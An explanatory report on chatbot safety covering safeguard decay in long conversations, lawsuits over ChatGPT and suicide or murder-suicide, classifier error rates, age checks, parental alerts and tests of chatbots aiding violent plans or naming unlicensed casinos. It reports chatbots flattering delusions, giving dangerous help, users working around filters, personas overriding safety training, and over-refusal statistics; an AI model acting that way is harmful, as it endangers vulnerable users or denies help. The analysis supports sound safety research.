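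Long use also increases risk simply because it involves more messages. Suppose a safeguard works on 99.9% of sensitive messages and never weakens. Someone who sends 1,000 such messages still has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of receiving at least one bad reply. Researchers therefore can't conclude from a bad reply late in a long conversation that the safeguards got worse. They have to compare the failure rate per message early and late in conversations.

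### Tests over several turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) describes the best-known experiment on longer conversations, which tested 15 models in simulated conversations on six kinds of ordinary writing and problem-solving tasks. In one condition, the model received complete instructions in a single message. In the other, it started with incomplete instructions, and a simulated user supplied the rest over several turns, much as a person planning a trip might ask for a train to Leeds, then mention the day, then add that one passenger uses a wheelchair.

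Performance fell by an average of 39% when the instructions came in pieces, though the same paper also gives a figure of 35%. The models lost some of their ability to do the tasks, but their reliability fell more. Once a model made a mistake, it usually did not recover, as one would expect if the mistake stayed in its context.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues dispute that explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026). They argue that the models can still do the tasks but misread what the user is asking for, and they report that a method aimed at this misunderstanding recovered much of the lost performance. Chen, Wu and Leskovec wrote in *Found in Conversation* (May 2026) that even leading models still had the problem. They reduced it by using one model as both teacher and student. The teacher saw the whole task at once, while the student saw it in pieces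 and learned to match the teacher's replies. After this training, models from four families reached 92–100% of their single-message performance.

Chen and colleagues retrained small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so their result doesn't measure the gap in the current ChatGPT or Gemini. It does suggest that much of the decline comes from how developers train models, and that they can reduce it. Both papers cover tasks in which the user wants a correct result and gradually supplies the facts. But someone who describes a growing fear over several months may supply mistaken facts, and no software can grade the reply.

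The clearest evidence on safety in long conversations is OpenAI's own statement of 26 August 2025, in which the company said that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, it said, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI also said that if a user who had not slept for two nights enthusiastically claimed to be invincible and able to drive around the clock, ChatGPT might treat this as play, ask curious questions and so reinforce the belief. The company did not say how often either failure occurred or after how many messages.

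### The Raine case

OpenAI published that statement on the day the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over their son's suicide. They allege that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. They also allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Their claims are for wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

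In its court response that November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company's lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. They also wrote that he had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it and that people around him had ignored his cries for help. The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

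The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's filing disturbing and objected that the company was blaming Adam Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The family says OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model then in ChatGPT, despite concerns about flattery and safety. OpenAI responded in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted Raine's chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

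Both sides' central claims about the chats could be true. A product can refer a teenager to a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous replies in between, a pattern OpenAI had described in August. The number of referrals would be more informative alongside counts of the messages that called for a referral and the replies that broke the company's rules.

On 3 February 2026 a judge combined the Raines' case with 11 others in one coordinated proceeding, although they opposed this. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) also paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over. In their petition, the lawyers who sought coordination argued that ChatGPT fostered "harmful psychological dependency" through its memory, human-like manner, constant availability and heightened sycophancy. The coordinated cases arise from GPT-4o, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law Project, one of the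 groups representing the families. In August, a year after the Raines sued, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

Other plaintiffs have since sued. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October 2026, and five private complaints. The states accuse OpenAI of a range of illegal conduct, and many of their claims resemble those that Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media.

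### The Soelberg cases

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025 at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. In December her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025).

This case is one of those the San Francisco court coordinated. A second suit, which Emily Lyons filed in federal court, covers the same events but focuses on whether ChatGPT contributed to Soelberg's own suicide, according to the Daily Journal (2026). OpenAI asked the federal judge to halt or dismiss it, arguing that it was too similar to the state case. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, so the two suits can now run at the same time, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal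 claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had done what the plaintiffs allege.

OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement on all the mental health cases. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) argues that first filings often leave out many of the circumstances. The company has also acknowledged, without referring to Soelberg, that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, though it called these failures rare.

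### Whether the product caused the harm

Psychiatric Times published *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025) on the day of OpenAI's August statement. OpenAI had admitted that its safeguards could fail, not that ChatGPT caused psychiatric harm. Bad replies don't always injure the user, and a user can come to serious harm even when the replies are good.

Court records are the best evidence of what happened in a particular conversation. Complete transcripts, with times and model versions, can establish whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea, whether the chatbot challenged it, and what the safety systems did. In the Soelberg cases, it matters a great deal whether ChatGPT or Soelberg first suggested that his mother was part of a plot. If Soelberg raised the idea and ChatGPT agreed, the allegation would be that ChatGPT reinforced his suspicion.

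A transcript can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. It also leaves out most of the person's life, including lost sleep, drugs, illness and conversations with other people. Evidence of earlier distress doesn't show whether the chatbot contributed to a death either. Raine's history, as OpenAI presents it, might mean that he would have died anyway, or that he was especially vulnerable to a faulty product. The chatbot could also have contributed to his death without being the only cause.

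Companies, unlike courts, can count signs of crisis across all their users. Suppose a company has 1.2 billion weekly users and its safety classifier flags one in 1,000, or 1.2 million people a week. If the classifier wrongly flags one in every 2,000 users who are not in crisis, about half of the 1.2 million are false alarms. Even an accurate count could not distinguish people the product had made worse from people who had turned to it because they were already unwell.

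Similarly, counting deaths among users does not by itself show whether a chatbot raises or lowers the suicide rate. If the yearly rate were 10 in 100,000 without any chatbot, 120,000 people in a population of 1.2 billion would die by suicide each year. A chatbot that raised or lowered that rate by 1% would cause or prevent 1,200 deaths a year. Lawsuits would probably follow in either case, because some of the people who died would have talked to the chatbot about suicide.

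The order of events can help to show whether a chatbot contributed to a user's delusions or the delusions led to heavy use. The chatbot is a more plausible cause if the user's messages become more delusional only after weeks of heavy use and agreeable replies than if the delusions came first. Even when the heavy use came first, something else may have caused both the use and the delusions. For example, an illness that is just beginning can keep a person awake at night, and they may talk to a chatbot for hours.

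Stronger evidence would come from comparing people who received different versions of a product for reasons unrelated to their health. OpenAI's change of default model in August 2025 offers a rough comparison, although other events that month could also affect the results. A staged rollout, in which a company gives a new version to growing groups of users, would be better if the company chose the groups at random. Researchers could then follow volunteers from each group and ask about their sleep, their beliefs and how often they see friends. The company should not withhold a safeguard it knows works, but it could test different memory settings or break reminders this way. Such a study would estimate a design's average effect, so a jury would still have to decide what happened in an individual case such as Adam Raine's.

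### Remedies and their measured effects

OpenAI has published more figures on its remedies than on the harm. Nearly all of these figures come from its own tests, in which it compared ChatGPT's replies with the behaviour it wanted.

| Change | What OpenAI measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, August 2025 | Undesired replies in mental health emergencies | More than 25% fewer |
| Retraining, October 2025 | Desired replies on suicide and self-harm | Up from 77% to 91% |
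| Retraining, October 2025 | Desired replies on emotional dependency | Up from 50% to 97% |
| Safety updates, May 2026 | Safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm | Improved by 50% |
| Safety updates, May 2026 | Safe replies in long conversations about harming others | Improved by 16% |

OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the October retraining. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports an overall reduction of 65–80% in replies that fell short. The percentages in the table are from The Decoder, which also reported that outside experts had reviewed more than 1,800 replies and that GPT-5 gave 39–52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o. The improvement on emotional dependency ran against an earlier commercial aim, as a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 had described time with real people as competition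 for ChatGPT.

OpenAI also reported that the retrained model was more than 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations. The meaning of that figure depends on what the company counted. If 95% were the success rate for each sensitive reply, and failures were independent, the chance of 20 good replies in a row would be about 36%.

OpenAI's May 2026 updates dealt more directly with risk that emerges over time. A request that looks harmless by itself may mean something else after an earlier message about self-harm, so OpenAI trained ChatGPT to connect the two. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) also introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later chat. Across separate conversations, the rate of safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and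 self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

These gains are probably real, but the company did not give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean that the success rate rose from 40% to 60%, which leaves four failures in ten, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves one in ten. The tests also used deliberately difficult conversations and did not measure whether users felt better or were better off afterwards.

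A chatbot with no memory between chats could not carry a delusion forward, but it would also have no record that the user had talked about suicide the night before. OpenAI's compromise is safety summaries, which are separate notes kept for a limited time and used only for serious safety concerns. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Inaccuracy matters because a false note could make ChatGPT treat a novelist's research as a personal crisis. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in how users rated everyday replies with and without the notes. Ordinary memory still needs its own limits, such as recording a claim about a neighbour as something "the user believes".

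Another remedy is to change models partway through a conversation. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it planned to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. This can help only if the product detects that a conversation has become sensitive. The new model also receives the same history, including the previous model's agreement with the user, unless the product removes or summarises some of it. A useful test would therefore switch models at different points in the same long conversation and compare the next replies with the full history and a shortened one.

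ChatGPT began showing break reminders during long sessions in 2025, and OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when they appeared. These reminders don't depend on recognising distress. A reminder might persuade someone to go to bed, but if they return to the same chat in the morning, the model continues from the same context. OpenAI could measure the effect by showing reminders to a random half of the users who reach a given session length. It would need to record whether users stopped and what happened when they came back.

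Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the training by subtracting points from a reply that agrees with a user's false belief. In the example with two replies, the smallest sufficient penalty is 0.405, which cancels the raters' preference and leaves the odds where they were before training. Their analysis shows that this penalty prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. They have not tested this minimal correction, although earlier researchers reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty. Agreement is hard to detect because a reply can support a false belief through what it emphasises. The developer also has to know that the belief is false, which is easy for a trivia question but much harder for a user's account of their own family.

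## Safety filters, crisis responses and age checks

Companies prevent dangerous replies partly through training and partly through separate software that labels messages, estimates ages and decides whether to alert somebody. Each of these protections can miss something harmful or interfere with a harmless conversation, and reducing one kind of error often increases the other.

| Protection | What goes in | What it decides | If it misses | If it overreacts |
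|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The whole context | Whether to answer, refuse or help in part | The user gets dangerous help | A nurse or a novelist gets no answer |
| Safety classifier | A message, a reply or a conversation | Whether to label it harmful or a sign of crisis | Later protections never start | The product interrupts a harmless chat |
| Routing | The classifier's label | Which model replies | An ordinary model handles a crisis | The user waits for a more guarded reply |
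| Crisis message or referral | The label, sometimes with a human review | Whether to show a helpline or contact somebody | Nobody learns of the danger | Police visit an innocent person |
| Age estimate | Stated age, account history, habits | Whether teenage limits apply | A child gets the adult product | An adult gets the teenage one |
| Parental controls | A parent's settings, signs of distress | Which features work and whether to alert the parent | The parent hears nothing | The parent learns something private and harmless |

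### Refusals trained into the model

A model generates a trained refusal the same way it generates any other response. During training, developers reward the model for declining certain requests, which makes a refusal the most likely response to similar requests but doesn't guarantee it. A model that refuses a request 99% of the time will still help about one in every hundred people who ask, and rewording the request changes that rate.

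OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) is a public document on how the company's models should behave. Its October 2025 edition generally requires a model to follow instructions, except in specific categories that call for refusal or a "safe completion", in which the model declines the unsafe part of a request and cautiously helps with the rest. For example, someone who asks how many tablets would poison a toddler may be a parent who has just found an open bottle, or may be planning harm. A safe completion could explain what to do when a child swallows tablets and give the number of a poison centre, without naming a lethal dose. This answer would still frustrate a parent who only wanted to know whether two tablets were dangerous.

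### Safety classifiers and rare events

A safety classifier typically scores how likely each message, reply or conversation is to belong to a category such as self-harm. The company chooses a threshold, and the product reacts to any score above it. In August 2025 OpenAI said that some content it should have blocked had got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe the content was, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also flags more of the harmless conversations, which far outnumber them.

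Suppose a product handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 0.15%, or 1,500, contain signs of suicidal planning. Its classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

Real cases caught: 1,500 × 0.95 = 1,425

Real cases missed: 1,500 − 1,425 = 75

False alarms: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985

Share of alerts that are right: 1,425 / (1,425 + 9,985) ≈ 12.5%

The classifier labels about 99% of all conversations correctly, yet seven of every eight alerts are false.

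The 0.15% matches an estimate OpenAI published in October 2025, except that the company counted users. It found that about 0.15% of people active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this came to over a million people, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025). OpenAI also estimated that an even smaller share of messages contained such signs. The last column below applies the same imaginary classifier to each message separately.

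| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Message alerts that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 4.5% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.9% |

The two suicide figures use different definitions, and only the one for messages includes implicit signs. OpenAI did not publish the share of real cases its system catches or its false-alarm rate with these estimates, so the 95% and the 1% are assumptions. The company did acknowledge the problem. It compared it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

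If OpenAI simply counted the users its system flagged, the false-alarm rate can't have been 1%, because false alarms alone would then have come to about 1% of users, far above the published 0.15%. Even a rate of 0.1% would distort the estimate. If the system also caught 95% of real cases, only about 0.05% of users would really have shown these signs, and two in three flagged users would not have. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, and it warned that small differences in measurement could change its figures significantly.

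A company could choose a stricter threshold. If the classifier then caught 80% of real cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, it would miss 300 people instead of 75, but it would raise only about 1,000 false alarms and be right in 55% of its alerts. Which setting is better depends on what an alert does. If a miss does harm M, a false alarm does harm F, and p is the chance that the case is real, the product should act when

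p × M > (1 − p) × F

If missing a crisis is 99 times as bad as showing someone an unnecessary helpline number, the product should show the number whenever the probability of a crisis is above 1%. For a more intrusive response, missing a crisis might be only three times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold would then be 25%. One classifier can therefore trigger several protections, each with its own threshold.

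### Sending the conversation to another model

A chatbot can switch users to a different model at even weak signs of distress, because switching someone by mistake does little harm. OpenAI had started sending distressed users to its reasoning models by September 2025, and said these models applied safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). A user who is switched by mistake may wait longer for a reply or prefer the style of the model they chose.

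Suppose the ordinary model replies safely to 80% of messages from people in crisis and the reasoning model to 95%. If the classifier sends 95% of these messages to the reasoning model, the product replies safely to 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80, or about 94%. If it sends only half, the figure is 87.5%, even though the reasoning model is just as good.

### Helplines, emergency contacts and the police

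The mildest crisis response is a helpline number. OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's access to hotlines in 2025 and planned to let people add trusted contacts and reach emergency services more easily. Most users lose only a moment to a number they don't need, but a widow who wants to talk about her husband's suicide may feel rebuffed if she receives it after every message.

OpenAI tested its October 2025 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and related problems. Its automated grading rated 92% of the replies acceptable, up from 27% for the August version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that the company built these tests around cases its existing models had been getting wrong, so the results probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory replies fell by 65–80% overall in live conversations. Clinicians who rated the same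 replies agreed on whether they were good 71–77% of the time.

Calling the police requires much stronger evidence. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were planning an attack, that would be 1,200 people. A classifier that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged just 0.01% of everyone else would raise about 120,000 false alarms a week, more than 100 for every real case it caught. A company needs people to review these alarms, and the reviewers need a standard for when to call the police.

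Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account but judged that the chats did not meet its threshold for telling the police. The attacker then opened a second account, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. The family of a critically wounded child has sued, alleging that OpenAI had specific knowledge of long-range planning and did nothing. OpenAI had not publicly answered the suit at the time of the article, but it told the Canadian government that it would improve its detection of people who evade its safeguards. If the company did fail here, a better classifier alone might not have helped, because OpenAI had already detected the chats when it decided not to call the police.

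On 3 December 2026, ABC News reported in *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* that a coalition of state and local prosecutors wanted AI companies to expand their safeguards against people using chatbots to plan gun violence.

### Estimating a user's age

Some protections apply only to minors, and a child can enter a false date of birth, so in January 2026 OpenAI began using a model to estimate which accounts belong to people under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is usually active and patterns of use. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a person talks about. When the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the teenage limits, which reduce content such as graphic violence, sexual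 or violent role play, and material that promotes unhealthy dieting. Since August 2026 these limits have been part of a separate version for 13- to 17-year-olds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, this version applies automatically to anyone who gives an age in that range or whom the system estimates to be under 18.

OpenAI's age-check system at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Engadget put the number of teenagers on ChatGPT at around 100 million a week, so a 12% error rate would give about 12 million of them access to the adult product. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

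Age detection also mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that more than a few adult subscribers had been placed in the teenage version. Adults far outnumber teenagers, so even a low error rate misclassifies many of them. If ChatGPT has 1.1 billion adult users and misclassifies 1%, 11 million adults get the teenage limits. Lowering the threshold to protect more of the 12 million minors would increase that number.

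An adult placed in the teenage version has a reason to object, but a 15-year-old placed in the adult version usually doesn't. Appeals therefore give a company some evidence of how often adults are misclassified, but almost none for children. To count those children, the company would have to test the system on accounts whose owners' ages it knows from another source.

Adults who object also give up some privacy. They verify their age through an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie, a government identity document or, in some countries, both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. After someone verifies their age, OpenAI stops estimating it. As of November 2026, verification was not available to every account, although OpenAI said that adults whom the system had moved into the teenage version could use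 it at any time. People who never verify their age also give up some privacy, because OpenAI uses what they discuss, and when, to estimate it.

### Parental controls and alerts

A parent who links their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, control features such as memory, and receive a notice if the system detects acute distress. The parent can't read the conversations. In July 2026 OpenAI said it would also notify linked parents when a teenager broke its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*).

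The distress alerts did badly in a test published on 7 October 2026 by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families. Its Youth AI Safety Institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of the teenage version. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* says that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, but no alert arrived. Some of these conversations lasted an hour, according to Fowler (2026) in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Other protections did work, including the refusal of explicit sexual role play. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

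*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that testers triggered two alerts across 450 safety prompts. One conversation contains many prompts and needs only one alert, so this doesn't mean the system missed 448 emergencies. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is stronger evidence of a problem. If each of 12 conversations deserved an alert and had an independent 22% chance of producing one, there would be only about a 5% chance of no alerts at all. The true chance per conversation was therefore probably below 22%, unless a single fault affected all the accounts. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. If the link between parent and child failed, the parent would receive no alerts, just as if the classifier had missed every crisis.

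More sensitive alerts could also reveal to parents what a teenager has asked a chatbot but isn't ready to tell them, and in some families the parent is the source of the danger. Teenagers who expect an alert may stop confiding in the product or use an account their parents don't know about. Character.AI took the broader step of barring minors from open-ended chat, which still requires the company to know who is a minor.

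### Harm spread over several messages

A classifier that checks one message at a time can miss a plan that is obvious from the whole conversation. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning harm, and each of six messages is five times as likely to come from such a person as from anyone else. Every message multiplies the odds by five:

odds after n messages = (1/9,999) × 5ⁿ

| Messages considered together | Chance that the user is planning harm |
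|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 0.25% |
| 4 | 5.9% |
| 6 | 61% |

If the filter checks each message separately, the chance is 0.05% for each, far too low to justify a block. A filter that checks all six together would have good reason to act. The calculation assumes that each message adds independent evidence, but real messages on one subject overlap, so the chance would rise more slowly. A novelist researching a thriller might also send much the same six messages.

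The model receives the earlier messages in a conversation, so its trained refusals can respond to a pattern that a filter on single messages would miss, although this protection may weaken in long conversations. People can also spread requests over separate chats, which is why OpenAI introduced temporary safety notes in 2026. To use these notes, the company must record some of the most sensitive things people tell it. Auditors have also begun to test whole conversations, as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) did with four chatbot products.

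### The test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

In March 2026 CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a test from late 2025 in which the danger became clear over four messages. It covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes the 18 scenarios, which included school shootings, political assassinations and bombings.

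In each scenario, two messages suggested that the user was considering violence, and two more asked for practical help. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that the researchers ran each scenario twice and collected 720 replies. That total fits ten chatbots each answering two requests for help in 18 scenarios, run twice, which gives 72 scored replies per chatbot.

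Voronoi's *Research* lists three possible scores for each reply. A reply counted as assistance if it contained information that the researchers judged could support violence, even without full instructions. It counted as a refusal if the chatbot declined to help, and as not actionable if it provided nothing useful or harmful. The researchers also recorded whether the chatbot discouraged violence.

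| Chatbot, late 2025 | Replies that assisted |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% |
| Meta AI | 97% |
| ChatGPT | 61% |
| Claude | 31% |
| All ten together | about 75% |

All of the ten chatbots except My AI and Claude assisted in more than half of their replies. Only Claude consistently discouraged violence, doing so in 76% of its replies, compared with 12% across all ten. Claude refused 49 of 72 requests (68%) and assisted with nearly a third, although some coverage presented it as the one that reliably refused. Since it discouraged violence more often than it refused, a few replies must have warned the user and still given usable information.

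In one refusal, Claude cited the "clear pattern of your questions", so it was responding to the earlier messages as well as the latest. Many of the final requests would have been ordinary from a user who had not mentioned violence. In one Character.AI exchange, a notice that the product had filtered the content appeared only after the harmful text. A filter on replies has to act before the text appears, so it must delay text that most products display as the model produces it.

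With 72 replies for each chatbot, sampling error alone could move ChatGPT's 61% by about 11 points either way, and by more if replies to the same scenario tended to agree. Sampling error can't explain the gap between Perplexity and Claude. A more serious limitation is that the published results don't cover harmless requests, so a chatbot that refused everything would have had a perfect score. The researchers could have sent the last two requests in a fresh chat, without the hostile opening. A chatbot that helped there but refused in the original scenario would have shown that it used the context well.

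OpenAI called the test's methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since improved ChatGPT's ability to detect and refuse violent requests. Google said the test had used an older model that no longer powered Gemini, and that some of the model's replies were appropriate. Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes, and Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers. Meta added that it had contacted law enforcement about potential school attacks more than 800 times in 2025, but it also runs Facebook and Instagram, and the figure doesn't show how many of those cases involved its chatbot. The newer models may well do better, but the companies' replies didn't include a repeat of the test to confirm it.

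### Recommendations of unlicensed casinos

A chatbot can endanger people with a reply that resembles ordinary shopping advice, which is a less obvious subject for a filter than violence or self-harm. For two weeks, reporters at Investigate Europe asked seven chatbots (Meta AI, ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat) about online casinos in ten European countries, using each country's language. The chatbots recommended gambling sites without a European licence in three quarters of their replies, according to *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026).

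Some prompts asked directly for casinos outside the schemes that let problem gamblers bar themselves from all licensed sites. When the reporters asked this about Britain, all seven chatbots named sites that might let gamblers get round the ban. Other prompts were innocent, such as a request in Greece for casinos with good bonuses and fast payouts. ChatGPT responded to that request by recommending ten casinos, all on the Greek regulator's blacklist. Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed operators.

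Paulo Dimas, who heads the Center for Responsible AI in Portugal, blamed the enormous volume of illegal casinos' promotional pages, from which models learn to describe these sites in the casinos' own language. A classifier that looks for dangerous wording has little to detect in such a reply. The same recommendation may also be lawful in one country and illegal in another. Ordinary code could check each casino against the national register before the chatbot names it, which would be more dependable. Requests for ways around self-exclusion need a different response because they suggest that the person has a gambling problem.

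OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused to help with illicit behaviour and offered facts and lawful alternatives, which is hard to reconcile with the Greek list. Microsoft said Copilot had several layers of protection, including automated checks and human review. The other companies did not respond.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal is the rejection of a harmless request. It most harms people who have good reasons to discuss dangerous subjects, such as nurses, crime writers, survivors of abuse and relatives of someone who is suicidal. The chance of a wrongful block also grows with the length of a conversation. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, and errors are independent, about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations will include at least one block (1 − 0.99²⁰).

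OpenAI found that everyday replies were about as good with its safety notes as without them. That is reassuring for requests such as recipes and spreadsheet help, but few everyday chats come close to a subject that might trigger an unnecessary refusal. A more demanding test would use harmless conversations about suicide, violence and medicines, and count both refusals and dangerous replies.

A teenager refused by one chatbot can open another within seconds, and in the CNN test two of the ten chatbots assisted almost every time. A company that judges its stricter filter only by its own figures may therefore overestimate how much harm the filter prevents, while the nurse who needs an answer during a shift still bears the full burden of the refusal.

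## How the same model behaves differently in different products

The ten chatbots in the CNN test mostly ran on different models, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from the models and how much from the products. These effects are easier to separate when several companies build on the same model. Developers such as OpenAI sell access to their models through a programming interface, or API. A company that buys access, such as a toymaker or shop, writes its own system prompt, chooses its own filters and decides who the product is for.

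### Changing behaviour without retraining

Suppose two products send the same model the message "nobody would notice if I disappeared". The first product's system prompt describes a patient helper. The second product's system prompt gives the model the persona of Captain Vane, a cruel pirate who never drops the act. In the first product, the model will probably ask how the user is feeling and offer a helpline number. In the second, the message reads like a line of dialogue, so the model will most likely reply with a sneer from the captain. The model has the same training in both products, but the persona works against its safety training because characters in stories seldom respond to such a line with a helpline number.

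Companies can change much more than the prompt. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned four companion apps about their practices between July and September 2025, and its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* gives several examples. When Chai's classifier flagged a message as inappropriate, a different model answered it. Chai and Chub AI let users turn adult content on or off. Nomi later gave every companion a hidden instruction to reject child sexual abuse material and encouragement of self-harm. None of these measures required retraining the model that normally held the conversation.

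Voice input creates faults that a typed test would miss. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that Miko 3, a robot for children aged five to ten, sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", a shooting game meant for people aged 17 and over. The robot then chatted about the game, even when the user's age was set to five.

A product can also reward users for spending time on it. Miko 3 gave children "gems" for each day they played and let them exchange the gems for stickers. A company can choose replies with the same aim. If the model writes several replies and a second model picks one, the company can set the second model to favour the safest reply or the one most likely to make the user write back.

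These choices can multiply one another's effects. The chance that a harmful reply reaches the user is

chance that the model writes it in this context × chance that the filters miss it

Suppose a supplier tests its model with a plain system prompt. The model writes harmful replies to 0.2% of the test messages, and the supplier's filter misses a tenth of those replies, so 0.02% of messages get a harmful reply. A toymaker then buys access to the model, leaves out the filter, and adds a mischievous persona that leads the model to write harmful replies to 2% of messages. Without the filter, all of those replies reach users, a rate a hundred times higher than in the supplier's test. The model hasn't changed, and the supplier's test was accurate for the conditions it covered.

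### Who controls which setting

| Setting | Who usually controls it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Model supplier | OpenAI trains GPT-4o to decline some requests |
| Rules for business customers | Model supplier | OpenAI can cut off a toymaker |
| System prompt and permitted topics | Product maker or its contractor | The start-up Sierra powers Gap's chatbot |
| Persona | Product maker or users | Users wrote most of Character.AI's characters |
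| Filters | Product maker, or whoever hosts the model | An outside partner hosted one of Chai's models |
| Adult content | Users, if the product maker allows it | Chai and Chub AI offered a switch |
| Choice of model | Product maker, sometimes the buyer | Owners of the Kumma teddy bear could pick from a menu |

A company that trains its own model and sells the finished product controls nearly all of these. A company that buys a model may not know what data the supplier trained it on. It can still filter users' messages and the model's replies, and eSafety holds it responsible for doing so. But another company may run the filters. Chai said that the partner hosting one of its models ran the safety checks, and that these covered users' messages but not the model's replies.

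### Companion apps

Two former Google employees founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users talk to a huge range of characters, most of which other users made, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The company therefore supplied the model and the filters, while users wrote many of the personas.

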